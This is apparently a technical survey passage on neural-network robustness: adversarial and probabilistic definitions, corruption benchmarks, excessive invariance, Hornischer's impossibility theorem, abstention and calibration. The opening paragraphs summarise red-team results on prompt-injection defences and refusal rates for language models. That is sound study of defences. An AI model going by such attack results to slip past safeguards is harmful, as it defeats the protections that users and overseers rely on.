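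A proof can help here too if it covers a narrow enough property. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) combines an empirically tested defence against injected instructions with a proved boundary on what can authorise an action. Under adaptive attack, the share of injections the tested defence stopped fell from 94% to 87%. None of 12 attempts got past the boundary. Those 12 failures would be weak evidence on their own, since an attack that works one time in five fails 12 times in a row about 7% of the time. Confidence in the boundary comes from the proof, which covers only what can authorise an action, not everything the model might write.

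Defences for language models have a drawback similar to the loss of accuracy, because they make models refuse harmless requests. A model that refused every request would be perfectly robust but useless, much like the coin-tossing classifier. In the layered-defence experiments, a simple reminder to the model reduced attack success by 11.7 percentage points for each additional percentage point of false refusals. The layered defence, which was the strongest overall, reduced it by only 2.9 points for each additional point of false refusals.

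Refusals can also distort comparisons between models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested several versions of Anthropic's language model, Claude. Its overall measure of vulnerability fell from 5.76% for Opus 4.8 to 2.72% for Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% for the minor update Fable 5.1. But Fable 5.1 answered 76.4% of a matched set of adversarial prompts, while Fable 5 answered 56.1%. Under one type of adaptive attack, the raw rates were 8.75% for Fable 5.1 and 5.02% for Fable 5. After the study controlled for how often each model answered, the rates were 12.1% and 9.7%, a smaller gap in both absolute and relative terms. Some of Fable 5's apparent robustness was therefore reluctance to answer, and a buyer can't assume that a result for one version holds for the next.

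## Robustness as stability under noise and changed conditions

Dim lighting and dust on the lens arise by chance, not from an attacker, so the eye clinic mainly needs to know how often they change a diagnosis. Probabilistic robustness requires that a random perturbation change a network's prediction with no more than a set probability, such as 1%.

### Definitions based on chance

For a single input x, the condition is:

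P( f(x′) ≠ f(x) ) ≤ q  where x′ is a randomly disturbed version of x

Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, extend this to a whole network. They draw an image from the data, disturb it at random, and measure how likely the network is to misclassify it. As with robust accuracy, the answer has to be right as well as stable. The statistically robust risk, their more general version, allows any measure of loss instead of a count of errors, so a missed disease can count for more than a false alarm.

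Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *𝜀-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, require the network to correctly classify more than a share 1 − ε of the points within some distance of an image, where ε is a share of failures, not a distance. They use this standard because almost everything fails the worst-case test. They cite a finding that, for a well-trained network on ImageNet, over 90% of the regions within 2/255 of an image were unsafe. The worst-case test can't distinguish an image with one misclassified neighbour in a billion from an image with one in three.

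Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, limit how far the output moves:

P( ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k · ‖x′ − x‖, given ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ ) ≥ 1 − ε

In this definition, x and x′ are two separate inputs from the real world that lie within δ of each other. The definition suits inputs that consist of a few sensor readings, which often nearly repeat, but it is less useful for photographs, because two independently taken pictures are almost never that close. Mangal and colleagues describe an algorithm for checking the condition but report no experiments with it.

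### Random noise and the worst case

The linear classifier from the previous section shows how much chance and the worst case can differ. It has 10,000 pixels with weights of +0.01 or −0.01 and a score of 2, and an adversary can bring the score to zero by moving every pixel by 0.02. Suppose instead that a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.02. Each pixel then moves the score by 0.0002 in a random direction. Most of these movements cancel, and the standard deviation of their sum is:

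√10,000 × 0.0002 = 0.02

The score has to fall by 2, or 100 standard deviations, to reach zero. Exactly one of the 2^10,000 possible patterns of coin tosses lowers it that much. Normally distributed noise would need a standard deviation of about 0.86 per pixel to flip the label one time in a hundred, and the full range from black to white is 1.

Deep networks can show the same contrast. Wang and colleagues trained one network on noisy CIFAR-10 images and another on adversarial ones, with both kinds of perturbation limited to about 8/255 per pixel. The noise-trained network was 92.4% accurate under random noise of that size but only 0.2% accurate under attack. The adversarially trained network was 88.1% accurate under noise and 40.1% accurate under attack. The attack was fairly simple, so 40.1% is only an upper bound on that network's accuracy under attack.

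If the clinic faces only noise of a known size, the noise-trained network is the better choice, and it trained about six times faster. The choice is harder if the noise may be stronger than expected. At roughly three times the limit, the noise-trained network fell to 76.0%, while the adversarially trained one stayed at 86.1%. A third network, trained on the stronger noise, reached 89.9%.

Probabilistic robustness is also much easier to check than adversarial robustness. If none of 3,000 noisy copies of a photograph changes the answer, we can be 95% confident that the probability of a change is below 0.1%. Huang and colleagues developed a statistical test of this kind and applied it to networks with more than 100 layers, which are usually far too large for a complete verifier to handle.

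### Corruption benchmarks

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built two standard tests of average performance from ImageNet photographs. The first, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of computer-generated damage, such as blur, snow, fog and heavy compression, at five levels of severity. The corruption error for one kind of damage adds up the network's error rates E at the five levels and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an image network from 2012:

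CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

The mean corruption error is the average over all 15 kinds of damage, after dividing a model's error on each kind by AlexNet's. The division adjusts for some kinds being harder than others. AlexNet therefore scores 100%, and lower scores are better.

A network can improve on this measure just by being more accurate overall. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore compute a relative corruption error, which first subtracts each network's error rate on clean images. Suppose a new network has an average error rate of 40% in fog and 20% on clean images, while AlexNet's rates are 60% and 40%. The new network's corruption error is 40/60, or 67%, but its relative corruption error is 20/20, or 100%, because fog adds 20 percentage points of error to both networks.

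Real networks showed a similar pattern up to 2019. ResNet-50, which is later and far more accurate than AlexNet, had a mean corruption error of 76.7% but a relative mean corruption error of 105.0%. ResNeXt-101, a larger network, did better on both measures, with 62.2% and 80.1%.

Those scores are now seven years old and don't describe current networks. Newer scores would also need careful interpretation, because Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the test corruptions but allowed any other training data. The huge collections of web images used to train some networks probably contain a lot of real fog and blur.

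The second test, ImageNet-P, uses short sequences in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame, for example by tilting or growing brighter. The flip probability measures how often the network's answer changes from one frame to the next. For noise, where the frames have no natural order, the test instead compares each frame's answer with the answer for the clean image. A small network, ResNet-18, had a flip probability of 15.6% when the picture gradually changed in size, or nearly five changes of answer over 31 frames.

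A network can improve on one of these tests and get worse on the other. Adding batch normalization, a common training technique, to one network made it more accurate in bad conditions, as measured by ImageNet-C, but less steady under slight changes, as measured by ImageNet-P.

### Whether worst-case and average-case rankings agree

For whole networks, resistance to attacks and resistance to accidental changes are related but far from identical, so both need testing. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial training helped against strong noise, but training on noise gave almost no protection against attacks. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence against attacks reduced the average flip probability by 41% on a smaller version of ImageNet-P, even though other researchers had already shown that attacks could defeat it.

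Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, ask whether an adversarial measure of robustness ranks individual predictions in the same order as a measure based on realistic disturbances. The adversarial measure is the distance from an input to the nearest input that would get a different answer. For the other measure, they estimate the probability that a realistic disturbance would change the answer. The order matters to a clinic that wants a doctor to review its least stable results.

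One of their examples is a rule that answers "yes" only if two measurements both exceed their thresholds. Suppose patient A is one unit above the first threshold and far above the second, while patient B is one unit above both. Each is one unit from a different answer, so they are equally robust by the adversarial measure. If the measurements have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one unit, A's answer changes 16% of the time and B's 29%. B's answer is less stable because an error in either measurement can change it.

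Scher and Trügler found that the two measures gave partly different rankings on two small standard datasets and in a network that predicts poor visibility at Graz airport in Austria. On the standard datasets, the agreement depended on the noise level, and a real application is unlikely to have exactly the level at which the measures agree best. The airport test is the most realistic because its weather data include ten alternative estimates for each hour, from which Scher and Trügler could work out how uncertain each input was. They found that many predictions had almost no chance of changing and none had more than an even chance, which they could not have learned from distances alone.

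None of these datasets has more than a few dozen input variables, so the results don't show how much the rankings differ for photographs. Scher and Trügler believe that their sampling method cannot handle inputs as large as photographs. This seems too pessimistic, since the precision of an estimate from 10,000 random samples doesn't depend on the number of pixels. The harder problems are describing how real photographs vary and catching very rare failures.

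### Natural shifts and effective robustness

A move to a new hospital changes the patients, cameras and staff all at once, which is harder to specify than computer-generated fog. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) use "natural distribution shift" for differences between collections of unmodified images. They tested 204 ImageNet networks on several such collections, including ImageNetV2, a new test set that other researchers made by repeating the procedure behind the original.

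On ImageNetV2, accuracy on the original test predicted accuracy on the new one almost perfectly for ordinary networks. A network that does well on the new images may therefore just be a better network overall. Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as the accuracy beyond that prediction:

ρ = accuracy on the new data − accuracy predicted from the original test

The prediction comes from a line fitted to 78 ordinary networks. Suppose other eye networks that are 95% accurate on clear photographs typically reach 84% in the clinic with the dim room. The hypothetical eye network reaches 88% there, so its effective robustness is 4 points, even though its accuracy still falls 7 points from 95%.

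Effective robustness can rise while a network's accuracy on new data falls, if its accuracy on the original test falls even further. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the new data that a training method produces. One of their tests scored networks on their worst answer in a set of nearly identical video frames. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. They did better on the frames than their modest accuracy on the original test would predict, but ordinary training still gave more right answers.

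Effective robustness to artificial disturbances was a poor guide to effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was only 0.24 for computer-generated corruptions and −0.05 for attacks, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Training on much more data helped most often, but only slightly. The best such network lost 7.5 points of accuracy instead of the usual 8.6, while another, trained on 300 million images, had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

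Results were better on other shifts. On a collection of sculptures, paintings and other renderings of familiar objects, one adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of +22.7 points and a relative robustness of +5.7. So the benefits of adversarial training depend on the shift, and the weak correlations on ImageNetV2 don't prove that it is useless outside the laboratory.

These networks date from 2020 or earlier, and their results may not hold for today's large pretrained models. Such models are also harder to assess this way because the prediction comes from networks trained on ImageNet. For a model trained on a large web dataset, the original ImageNet test may itself be a changed condition, so whether the model counts as effectively robust can depend on which networks it is compared with.

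### Posterior agreement

All these accuracy measures need correct labels, which a new clinic may not have for months. In *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, Carvalho, Jiménez Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) propose posterior agreement, a measure that needs no labels. It compares the probabilities a network gives for an image with those it gives for an altered version of that image.

For each image, they multiply each class's probability before the change by its probability after it, and add up the products. This overlap is 1 if the network is certain of the same class both times, and close to 0 if it is certain of different classes. With K classes, probabilities p before and p′ after, the measure is:

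PA = the highest value, over β ≥ 0, of the average of log( K · Σ p · p′ )

Changing β makes all the probabilities sharper or flatter together, and Carvalho and colleagues choose the value that gives the most agreement. The result lies between 0 and log K, which is about 0.69 for two classes.

Suppose a two-class network is equally confident about every image, and a tenth of its answers flip. Its posterior agreement is 0.37. If the network instead becomes completely undecided about that tenth, its posterior agreement is 0.62. Confident reversals therefore lower posterior agreement much more than indecision does, a difference that accuracy and flip probability do not reflect.

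When Carvalho and colleagues counted failed attacks on CIFAR-10, an undefended network looked misleadingly good, especially if only a few of the images had been attacked. Posterior agreement consistently ranked that network as weak. They also used the measure to choose which version of a network to keep during training. In experiments with altered handwritten digits, choosing by posterior agreement instead of accuracy raised later accuracy by up to 16.6 points and lowered it by 2.8 points at worst.

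Carvalho and colleagues want a robustness measure to ignore how well the network does its task, so a network that confidently calls every eye healthy gets the highest possible score. In the invented clinic, where a quarter of patients have diseased eyes, that network would be 75% accurate but find no disease. They also found that posterior agreement levelled off as they altered more features of the digits, while accuracy kept falling. They see this as evidence that robustness and performance are different things. It also gives the clinic a reason to check accuracy whenever it uses the measure.

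### Robustness curves

In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) measure how errors grow as noise increases. At each noise level, they add random noise to the test data many times and find the error that 95% of the trials stay below. They divide this by the error on the original data and plot the ratio against the noise level. A value of 2 on this robustness curve means that 95% of the trials had less than twice the original error. A noise level of 0.1 means that the noise added to each measurement has a standard deviation one tenth of that measurement's own.

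A curve is more useful than a score at a single noise level because it shows how much noise it takes for the model to start to degrade. Levene and Harris also reduce each curve to an index between 0 and 1, where a higher value is meant to indicate greater robustness. The table gives both results for their five datasets, with noise added to every numeric measurement.

| Data | Noise level at which error doubles | Index |
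|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths by year | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Flu vaccination rates | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Heart disease diagnosis | Above 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.15 | 0.17 |

In the first four rows, the error doubles sooner when the index is higher, because the index rescales all the curves to the same height before comparing them. The fitted curve for cancer deaths levels off at about 242 times the original error and the one for heart disease at about 2.2 times. Rescaling removes that difference, so a buyer should look at the curves and ignore the index.

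Even the curves can mislead, because they divide each network's error by its original error. The breast cancer network starts with an error of 0.020 and the heart disease network with 0.106. When the breast cancer network's error has doubled to 0.040, it is still less than half the heart disease network's error on undisturbed data. The two top-ranked datasets also contain only 31 examples each, and Levene and Harris tested those networks on their training examples.

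### What an average can hide

Suppose a network is 95% accurate under each of 14 kinds of image damage and 25% accurate under a fifteenth, a certain kind of blur. Its average accuracy is 90.3%, slightly higher than that of a network that is 90% accurate under all 15. But in a clinic whose camera produces that blur, the first network would be wrong three times out of four.

The simplest remedy is to report results for each condition separately and set a minimum for the worst one. Chance then determines the result within each condition, but a good result in one condition cannot make up for a bad result in another. The four-part definition already treats conditions this way.

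An average over patients can also hide a high risk to a few of them. If random noise flips 1% of the eye network's answers, every patient might have a 1% risk, or ten patients in 1,000 might get an answer that always flips. Taking three photographs and using the majority answer would reduce a 1% risk to about 0.03%, provided the noise is independent each time, but it wouldn't help patients whose answers always flip. A clinic therefore needs the flip probability for individual patients as well as the overall figure.

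### Choosing the disturbances

Any measure of probabilistic robustness depends on the disturbances chosen. The linear classifier almost never fails when each pixel changes independently, but a dim room darkens all the pixels together. Suppose 6,000 of its weights are positive and 4,000 negative. Darkening every pixel by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.01 × 2,000 = 2, which brings it to zero. Independent random changes of the same size would give the score a standard deviation of only 0.1, so failure would require a fall of 20 standard deviations. An engineer who tested only independent noise would find no failures and could approve the classifier for a clinic where dim evening light makes it fail.

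Huang and colleagues' definition also makes this choice, because counting the share of failing points within a distance treats all those points as equally likely. Hardly any of them look like an evenly darkened photograph. Scher and Trügler also found that the shape of the noise can matter even when its overall size stays the same. Changing which measurements varied together altered the estimates on one of their two standard datasets but made little difference on the other.

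Wang and colleagues argue that the chosen distribution doesn't have to model future disturbances exactly, as long as it includes every kind that causes concern. Their experiments support this for training. A network trained on one type of noise did reasonably well on another, and training on stronger noise than expected generally helped, though it reduced accuracy on clean images. But a failure rate also depends on how often disturbances occur. If a supplier promises that at most 1% of diagnoses will change, the disturbances in the test have to occur about as often as they do in the clinic.

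The clinic can estimate those frequencies from its own records, but the records won't cover a camera it hasn't bought yet. They are also little help against a deliberate attacker.

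## Why invariance alone can be the wrong demand

Many of the measures described so far count a changed answer as a failure. That is reasonable only if the correct answer has stayed the same. If a change to the input also changes the correct answer, a network that ignores it is wrong, and a test of invariance will record the mistake as a success.

### When the correct answer changes within the limit

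A network is robust at an input only if it gives the same answer to every input within a distance ε of it. For some inputs, the correct answer changes within that distance. A network that is right and robust at such an input must therefore be wrong about some nearby input.

Suppose each input is a single number x, and the correct answer is "diseased" above 0 and "healthy" below it. If a test point lies at 0.3 and the perturbation limit ε is 0.5, invariance requires the network to give the same answer everywhere from −0.2 to 0.8. A network that correctly answers "diseased" at 0.3 must then also answer "diseased" between −0.2 and 0, where the correct answer is "healthy".

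Robust accuracy can be higher for the mistaken classifier because researchers compare every answer within the limit with the test point's original label. Suppose there is a second test point at −0.9, whose range runs from −1.4 to −0.4. A perfect classifier, which switches its answer at 0, passes at −0.9 but fails at 0.3, so its robust accuracy is 50%. A classifier that wrongly switches at −0.3 passes at both points and scores 100%. If the second point were at −0.3 instead, no classifier could pass at both, because the two ranges would overlap and require different answers. The problem can therefore go unnoticed if the test data contain no examples of different classes that lie close together.

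The same thing can happen in photographs with small details. Suppose the only sign of disease in one of the invented clinic's photographs is a dark spot of 16 pixels, each 0.1 darker than its surroundings. Erasing the spot changes the photograph by an L2 distance of √16 × 0.1 = 0.4. Darkening all 10,000 pixels by 0.02 changes it by 2 but doesn't affect the correct diagnosis. A network that is robust at an L2 limit of 0.5 must give the same diagnosis with or without the spot, yet that limit is far too small to cover the harmless darkening.

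### Experiments on excessive invariance

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that ordinary networks already ignore much of what people see in a picture. They built a network that can run backwards, turning its final list of numbers into a picture. Only a small part of that list determines the answer (10 numbers for handwritten digits and 1,000 for ImageNet photographs). They combined those numbers from one image with the rest from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same class probabilities as the first. An attack on a conventional network, ResNet-152, had nearly the same effect.

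They also trained networks on digits with a planted clue, a single pixel whose position revealed the class. A conventional network made no errors on the training images, but it misclassified 73.8% of test digits without the clue. When the clue was a background texture and the test images paired textures with digits at random, the error rate was 87.8%. A new training method discourages the reversible network from leaving information about the class in the unused numbers. It reduced that network's error rate from 57.1% to 34.7% in the pixel test and from 73.7% to 60.0% in the texture test. None of these networks was trained for robustness, and the changes had no size limit, so the experiments don't show that demanding invariance makes the problem worse.

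*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a classifier that rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying a digit. The classifier is very robust to small changes, because few of them push a pixel across the threshold. But if the strokes that distinguish a 4 from a 1 are faint enough, rounding makes the two pictures identical.

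*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) tested robust networks on images of digits altered to change which digit people saw. For each of 100 test images, a program searched for a training image of a different digit that looked similar after slight rotations and shifts, then made the original look more like it, within a set limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then classified the altered images, mixed with unaltered ones. With an L∞ limit of 0.4, at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the handmade ones.

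One of the networks was proven to be at least 87% accurate under every change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated examples, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's judgement only 63% of the time. On the handmade examples, its answers matched people's judgement 12% of the time. The proof was mathematically correct, but it assumed that the original label was still right after every such change.

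Robust networks also agreed with people less often than an undefended one did. When automatically generated changes of up to 0.3 had altered people's answers, the undefended network agreed with people on 33% of the examples, while a network adversarially trained at that limit agreed on none. The larger the limit in training, the less often networks agreed with people. A network trained at 0.2 did worse than the undefended one even on changes of 0.3 or more, which were beyond its training limit.

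Tramèr and colleagues explain how such networks can still do well on ordinary tests. The digits in MNIST are centred and cleaned up, so features that have little to do with a digit's identity can predict it. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good guide to whether an MNIST digit is an 8, and it remains so under changes of 0.4. A network that relies on this count can pass a robustness test even when someone has redrawn the digit.

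These results are strong evidence against large limits, but weaker evidence against the ones researchers normally use for photographs. A limit of 0.4 is about 13 times the common limit of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which networks of the time could withstand large changes. They also cite work in which changes of 25/255, about three times the common limit, reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 photographs. Small limits are more dangerous for pictures where a tiny detail determines the answer, as it can in eye screening.

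### Smaller limits and human judgement

Shrinking the limit can remove the forced mistake, as any limit below 0.3 does in the one-dimensional case. But a single limit for all inputs has to be small enough for the input closest to a change in the correct answer, so it gives no protection against larger changes that are harmless. In the eye photograph, a limit below 0.4 lets the network respond to the spot but no longer requires it to ignore the darkening, which is five times as large. Setting a separate limit for each photograph would help, but engineers would need to know how much each photograph can change before its diagnosis changes.

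Another reply is to replace pixel distance with human judgement of sameness. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human judgement if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task. Anyone who had one could classify every image correctly by keeping one example of each class and assigning each new image to the class of the nearest example. There would then be no need to make another network robust.

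The proof doesn't rule out a more modest approach. An engineer who can't diagnose eye disease can still know that slightly darkening or rotating a photograph doesn't change the diagnosis, and can test the network on those changes. In the digit experiments, adding small rotations and shifts to robust training made networks agree with people more often, though those trained at large limits still did worse than an undefended network. Testing a list of changes gives no assurance about changes that aren't on it. The clinic should also include pairs of photographs in which a specialist has added or removed a sign of disease, and count it as an error if the network's answer stays the same.

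### A chain from one digit to another

Even if a limit is small enough that no correct answer changes within it, no ordinary classifier can be robust everywhere, as the earlier example of blending two photographs showed. The philosopher Levin Hornischer develops this difficulty into a theorem in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (2025). The paper distinguishes local robustness, which concerns one input, from global robustness, which concerns all the inputs a network may receive. The answer "2" is globally robust if, whenever the network gives it for a realistic image, the network also gives it for every realistic image within ε of that one. A global guarantee is appealing because it would cover photographs nobody has tested. Researchers also use several other definitions of robustness, and *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) finds no agreement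 among them.

The simple version of the theorem assumes that it is possible to turn any realistic image into any other gradually, with every image along the way also realistic. Take a 2 and a 7, and suppose the path between them has an L2 length of 9. With ε at 0.1, divide the path into 100 steps of 0.09:

1. The network classifies the first image as a 2.
2. Global robustness requires the same answer for everything within 0.1, which includes the second image.
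3. The second image is now also one that the network classifies as a 2, so the requirement applies to it as well, and the third image must get the same answer.
4. After 100 steps, the network has to classify the 7 as a 2.

The network must therefore give the answer "2" to every realistic image or to none. A smaller ε only makes the chain longer.

The assumption about gradual change may not hold. If the realistic images form separate clusters more than ε apart, the answer spreads only within a cluster. Yang and colleagues found such gaps between the classes in CIFAR-10, though only among the images in the dataset. Hornischer accepts that the result is harmless when each cluster contains only one class, but points out that many tasks lack such clean separation. Eye screening is probably one of them, because disease often develops slowly and a series of photographs could lead from a healthy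 eye to a diseased one in very small steps.

### The general theorem

Hornischer's main theorem concerns "trustworthy" behaviour, which he defines only through four principles. The theorem requires neither a distance nor gradual change. In the table, "similar" can mean whatever the theorem's user considers relevant.

| Principle | General form | Example with the answer "2" |
|---|---|---|
| Factivity | If a network behaves in some way robustly, it behaves that way | If the network answers "2" for all images similar to this one, it answers "2" for this one |
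| Robustness | Trustworthy behaviour is robust | If the network answers "2" for an image, it does so for all similar images |
| Countermodels | If trustworthy behaviour is absent somewhere, it is robustly absent somewhere | For a clear 7, and for everything similar to it, the network does not answer "2" |
| Moore-closure | If a behaviour is trustworthy, so is the fact that small changes cannot trick the network into it | It is also trustworthy that the network either answers "2" for an image or does not answer "2" for any similar image |

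Each principle looks reasonable, but together they rule out any boundary between images classified as a 2 and similar images that are not. To see why, call an image exposed if the network does not classify it as a 2 but does classify some similar image as a 2. Suppose an exposed image exists. By Moore-closure, not being exposed is trustworthy. The exposed image lacks this behaviour, so by Countermodels the behaviour must be robustly absent at some image, meaning that all images similar to that one are exposed. By Factivity, that image is exposed too.

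Since all the similar images are exposed, the network doesn't classify any of them as a 2. But the image in the middle is also exposed, so the network must classify at least one of those similar images as a 2. This is a contradiction, so there are no exposed images. The Robustness principle already forbids the opposite case, in which the network classifies an image as a 2 but not a similar one.

The argument adapts the logician Frederic Fitch's 1963 proof that if all truths can be known, all truths are already known. Anyone who wants a useful classifier has to reject at least one of the four principles or accept a weaker idea of robustness. Moore-closure is the least familiar principle, but rejecting it alone doesn't rescue the fixed-distance definition, because the chain argument doesn't use Moore-closure.

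### Three kinds of global robustness

Hornischer considers three ways to define robustness more precisely. One of them, uniform robustness, uses the same ε for every input, as in the chain argument. If "trustworthy" means robust in this sense, all four principles hold, so there can be no boundary between similar inputs. He concludes that uniform robustness is too strong for all but the simplest tasks.

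Non-uniform robustness requires only that each input have some range, however small, within which the answer stays the same. In the one-dimensional case, a classifier that answers "diseased" above 0 meets this requirement for every "diseased" answer. At 0.3 the answer holds within a distance of 0.3, and at 0.001 within 0.001. A chain of permitted steps can't carry the answer past 0, because the steps shrink as the chain approaches 0. Countermodels is the principle that fails. The only exposed point is 0.

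Hornischer considers this definition too weak. Suppose a network reports a stop sign whenever its probability is above 0.9. In typical networks, this probability changes smoothly with the pixels, so if an image scores 0.9001, the score stays above 0.9 within a tiny range around it. The definition therefore counts every such classifier as robust in its stop-sign answers, even if it is badly trained. Requiring a minimum range would exclude these cases but also bring back uniform robustness and the chain.

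Pichler and Tagliaferri (2026), in *Robust Classification in ML*, try to save the non-uniform option by changing what counts as a neighbourhood. A topology specifies which sets are neighbourhoods, without necessarily measuring distance. The usual topology for lists of pixels allows arbitrarily small neighbourhoods around every image, which is why so many answers count as robust. Pichler and Tagliaferri instead have a person mark the clear examples of a class, then build the smallest topology in which those examples form a neighbourhood.

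In their example, a network classifies five images as 8s and three as 7s, and the person marks three of the 8s as clear. The only two neighbourhoods are then the set of three clear 8s and the set of all eight images. The answer "8" is robust for the three clear images because it holds throughout the smaller neighbourhood. The other two 8s are borderline because the only neighbourhood that contains them also contains 7s. None of the 7s is robust, because the person marked none of them as clear.

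This account deliberately allows for borderline cases, which seems right for a clinic that cares more about obvious disease than about doubtful photographs. But it leaves much of the work to the person who labels the examples. A label can record that the answer for an image should be stable, but it doesn't show that a trained network will keep that answer when the lighting changes. Pichler and Tagliaferri suggest training networks on the additional labels, but they give a worked example, not an experiment. They leave to future work a measure of how robust an answer is.

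Hornischer's last option is a version of probabilistic robustness that gives nearby inputs more weight than distant ones. He thinks it is a promising compromise but leaves open whether it is satisfactory. His non-trivial example, which gives up Countermodels, has only two possible inputs. With continuous inputs, the old difficulty can return. If random noise is equally likely to move x up or down, a point just above 0 keeps the answer "diseased" barely more than half the time, so it fails if the required probability is 70%. The probabilistic definition is more useful for estimating how many answers are stable than for requiring that every answer be stable.

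### Why robust accuracy escapes the theorem

Robust accuracy requires local robustness only at the test points. If a test image is a 2, the network must classify everything within ε of it as a 2, but it doesn't have to be robust at those neighbouring points, so the requirement doesn't spread from neighbour to neighbour.

If the test points in the one-dimensional case are 0.3 and −0.3 and the perturbation limit is reduced to 0.2, the perturbed inputs range from 0.1 to 0.5 and from −0.5 to −0.1. A classifier that switches at 0 then has a robust accuracy of 100%. It isn't robust at 0.05, but this doesn't lower its robust accuracy because 0.05 is not a test point.

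A high score is therefore possible, but it doesn't show which new photographs will get robust answers. To find out, the clinic has to check each photograph as it arrives.

### Abstaining near the boundary

A network can have a guarantee that covers every input if it is allowed to abstain. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, call a network globally robust if it never gives two different answers to inputs within ε of each other. It may abstain on one or both. This is weaker than Hornischer's requirement, because an image classified as a 2 can have a neighbour on which the network abstains. The chain from a 2 to a 7 then has to pass through images on which the network abstains, because a single step is too small to skip them.

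Leino and colleagues build the strip from a Lipschitz bound, as in the certificates described earlier, but with a separate bound K for each class's score. Let j be the class with the highest score y. For each other class i, the network computes the score that i could effectively reach if a change of size r raised it as much as possible and lowered j as much as possible:

yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ) · r

The network abstains if this reaches yⱼ for any other class. If the scores are 3 and 1, both bounds are 1 and r = 0.5, the lower score can rise to 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, which is below 3, so the network answers. If the scores are 3 and 2.5 instead, the lower score can rise to 3.5, which is above 3, so the network abstains.

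Whenever this network answers, the original network gives the same answer everywhere within r. Setting r to ε/2 is enough for the global guarantee. Suppose this network gave different answers to two inputs within ε of each other. Their midpoint is within ε/2 of both, so the original network would have to give both answers there, which is impossible.

With ε = 0.5, the one-dimensional classifier can abstain from −0.25 to 0.25. It still classifies the test point at 0.3 correctly, and it need not make a mistake between −0.2 and 0. *Beyond Robustness* (2021) notes that any classifier can be made globally robust in a similar way, by letting it answer only in regions where an analysis has proved its answers stable. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) also finds that abstaining helps against a different attacker, who can move a network's internal representation of an image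 arbitrarily far in a random set of directions. The paper proves a negative result for classifiers that must always answer, and an upper limit on the errors of some that may abstain.

The guarantee can greatly reduce how many correct answers a network gives. On handwritten digits, with r at an L2 distance of 1.58, the network of Leino and colleagues was 97.0% accurate without abstention. With abstention, it answered only 62.8% of the digits correctly, so it declined about a third of those it would have got right. On CIFAR-10, with r at 36/255, the figures were 77.0% and 58.4%. Certified networks have since improved, and the 2026 network of Hu and colleagues did almost as well at three times that distance. But a network that always abstains satisfies the definition, so a buyer also needs to know how often the network answers and how often it is right.

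Abstention doesn't fix excessive invariance either. If the one-dimensional classifier wrongly switches at −0.3, it abstains from −0.55 to −0.05. Between −0.05 and 0 it still answers "diseased" when the correct answer is "healthy", even though the global guarantee holds.

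## Calibrated uncertainty as a criterion of robustness

A network that abstains near a decision boundary can still be wrong far from one, so the eye clinic also wants a warning when an answer is unreliable for any other reason. The CVPR tutorial likewise requires networks to "know when and what they don't know".

That demand combines four abilities, and a network can have some of them without the others. Calibration means that the network's stated confidence, usually the probability it gives its chosen class, matches how often it is right at that confidence. Ranking means giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Detection means flagging inputs unlike the training data. Abstention means declining to answer, usually so that a human decides instead.

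### Measuring confidence

Suppose the invented eye network classifies 200 photographs. It gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 answers at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right.

The expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

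ECE = (100/200) · |0.90 − 0.70| + (100/200) · |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.10

Another network gets the same 130 of 200 photographs right but gives 65% confidence every time. Its calibration error is zero, yet its confidence can't help anyone find the 70 wrong answers. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) points out that a network can get a perfect score for calibration by always giving the overall frequencies of the classes.

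The Brier score averages the squared difference between the confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Lower is better, and on average a network gets its best score by reporting its true chance of being right. (Another version adds up the squared differences over all the classes.)

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The eye network's 130 right and 70 wrong answers form 9,100 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 2,800 of them and ties in 4,500, so the AUROC is (2,800 + 2,250) / 9,100, or 0.55, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

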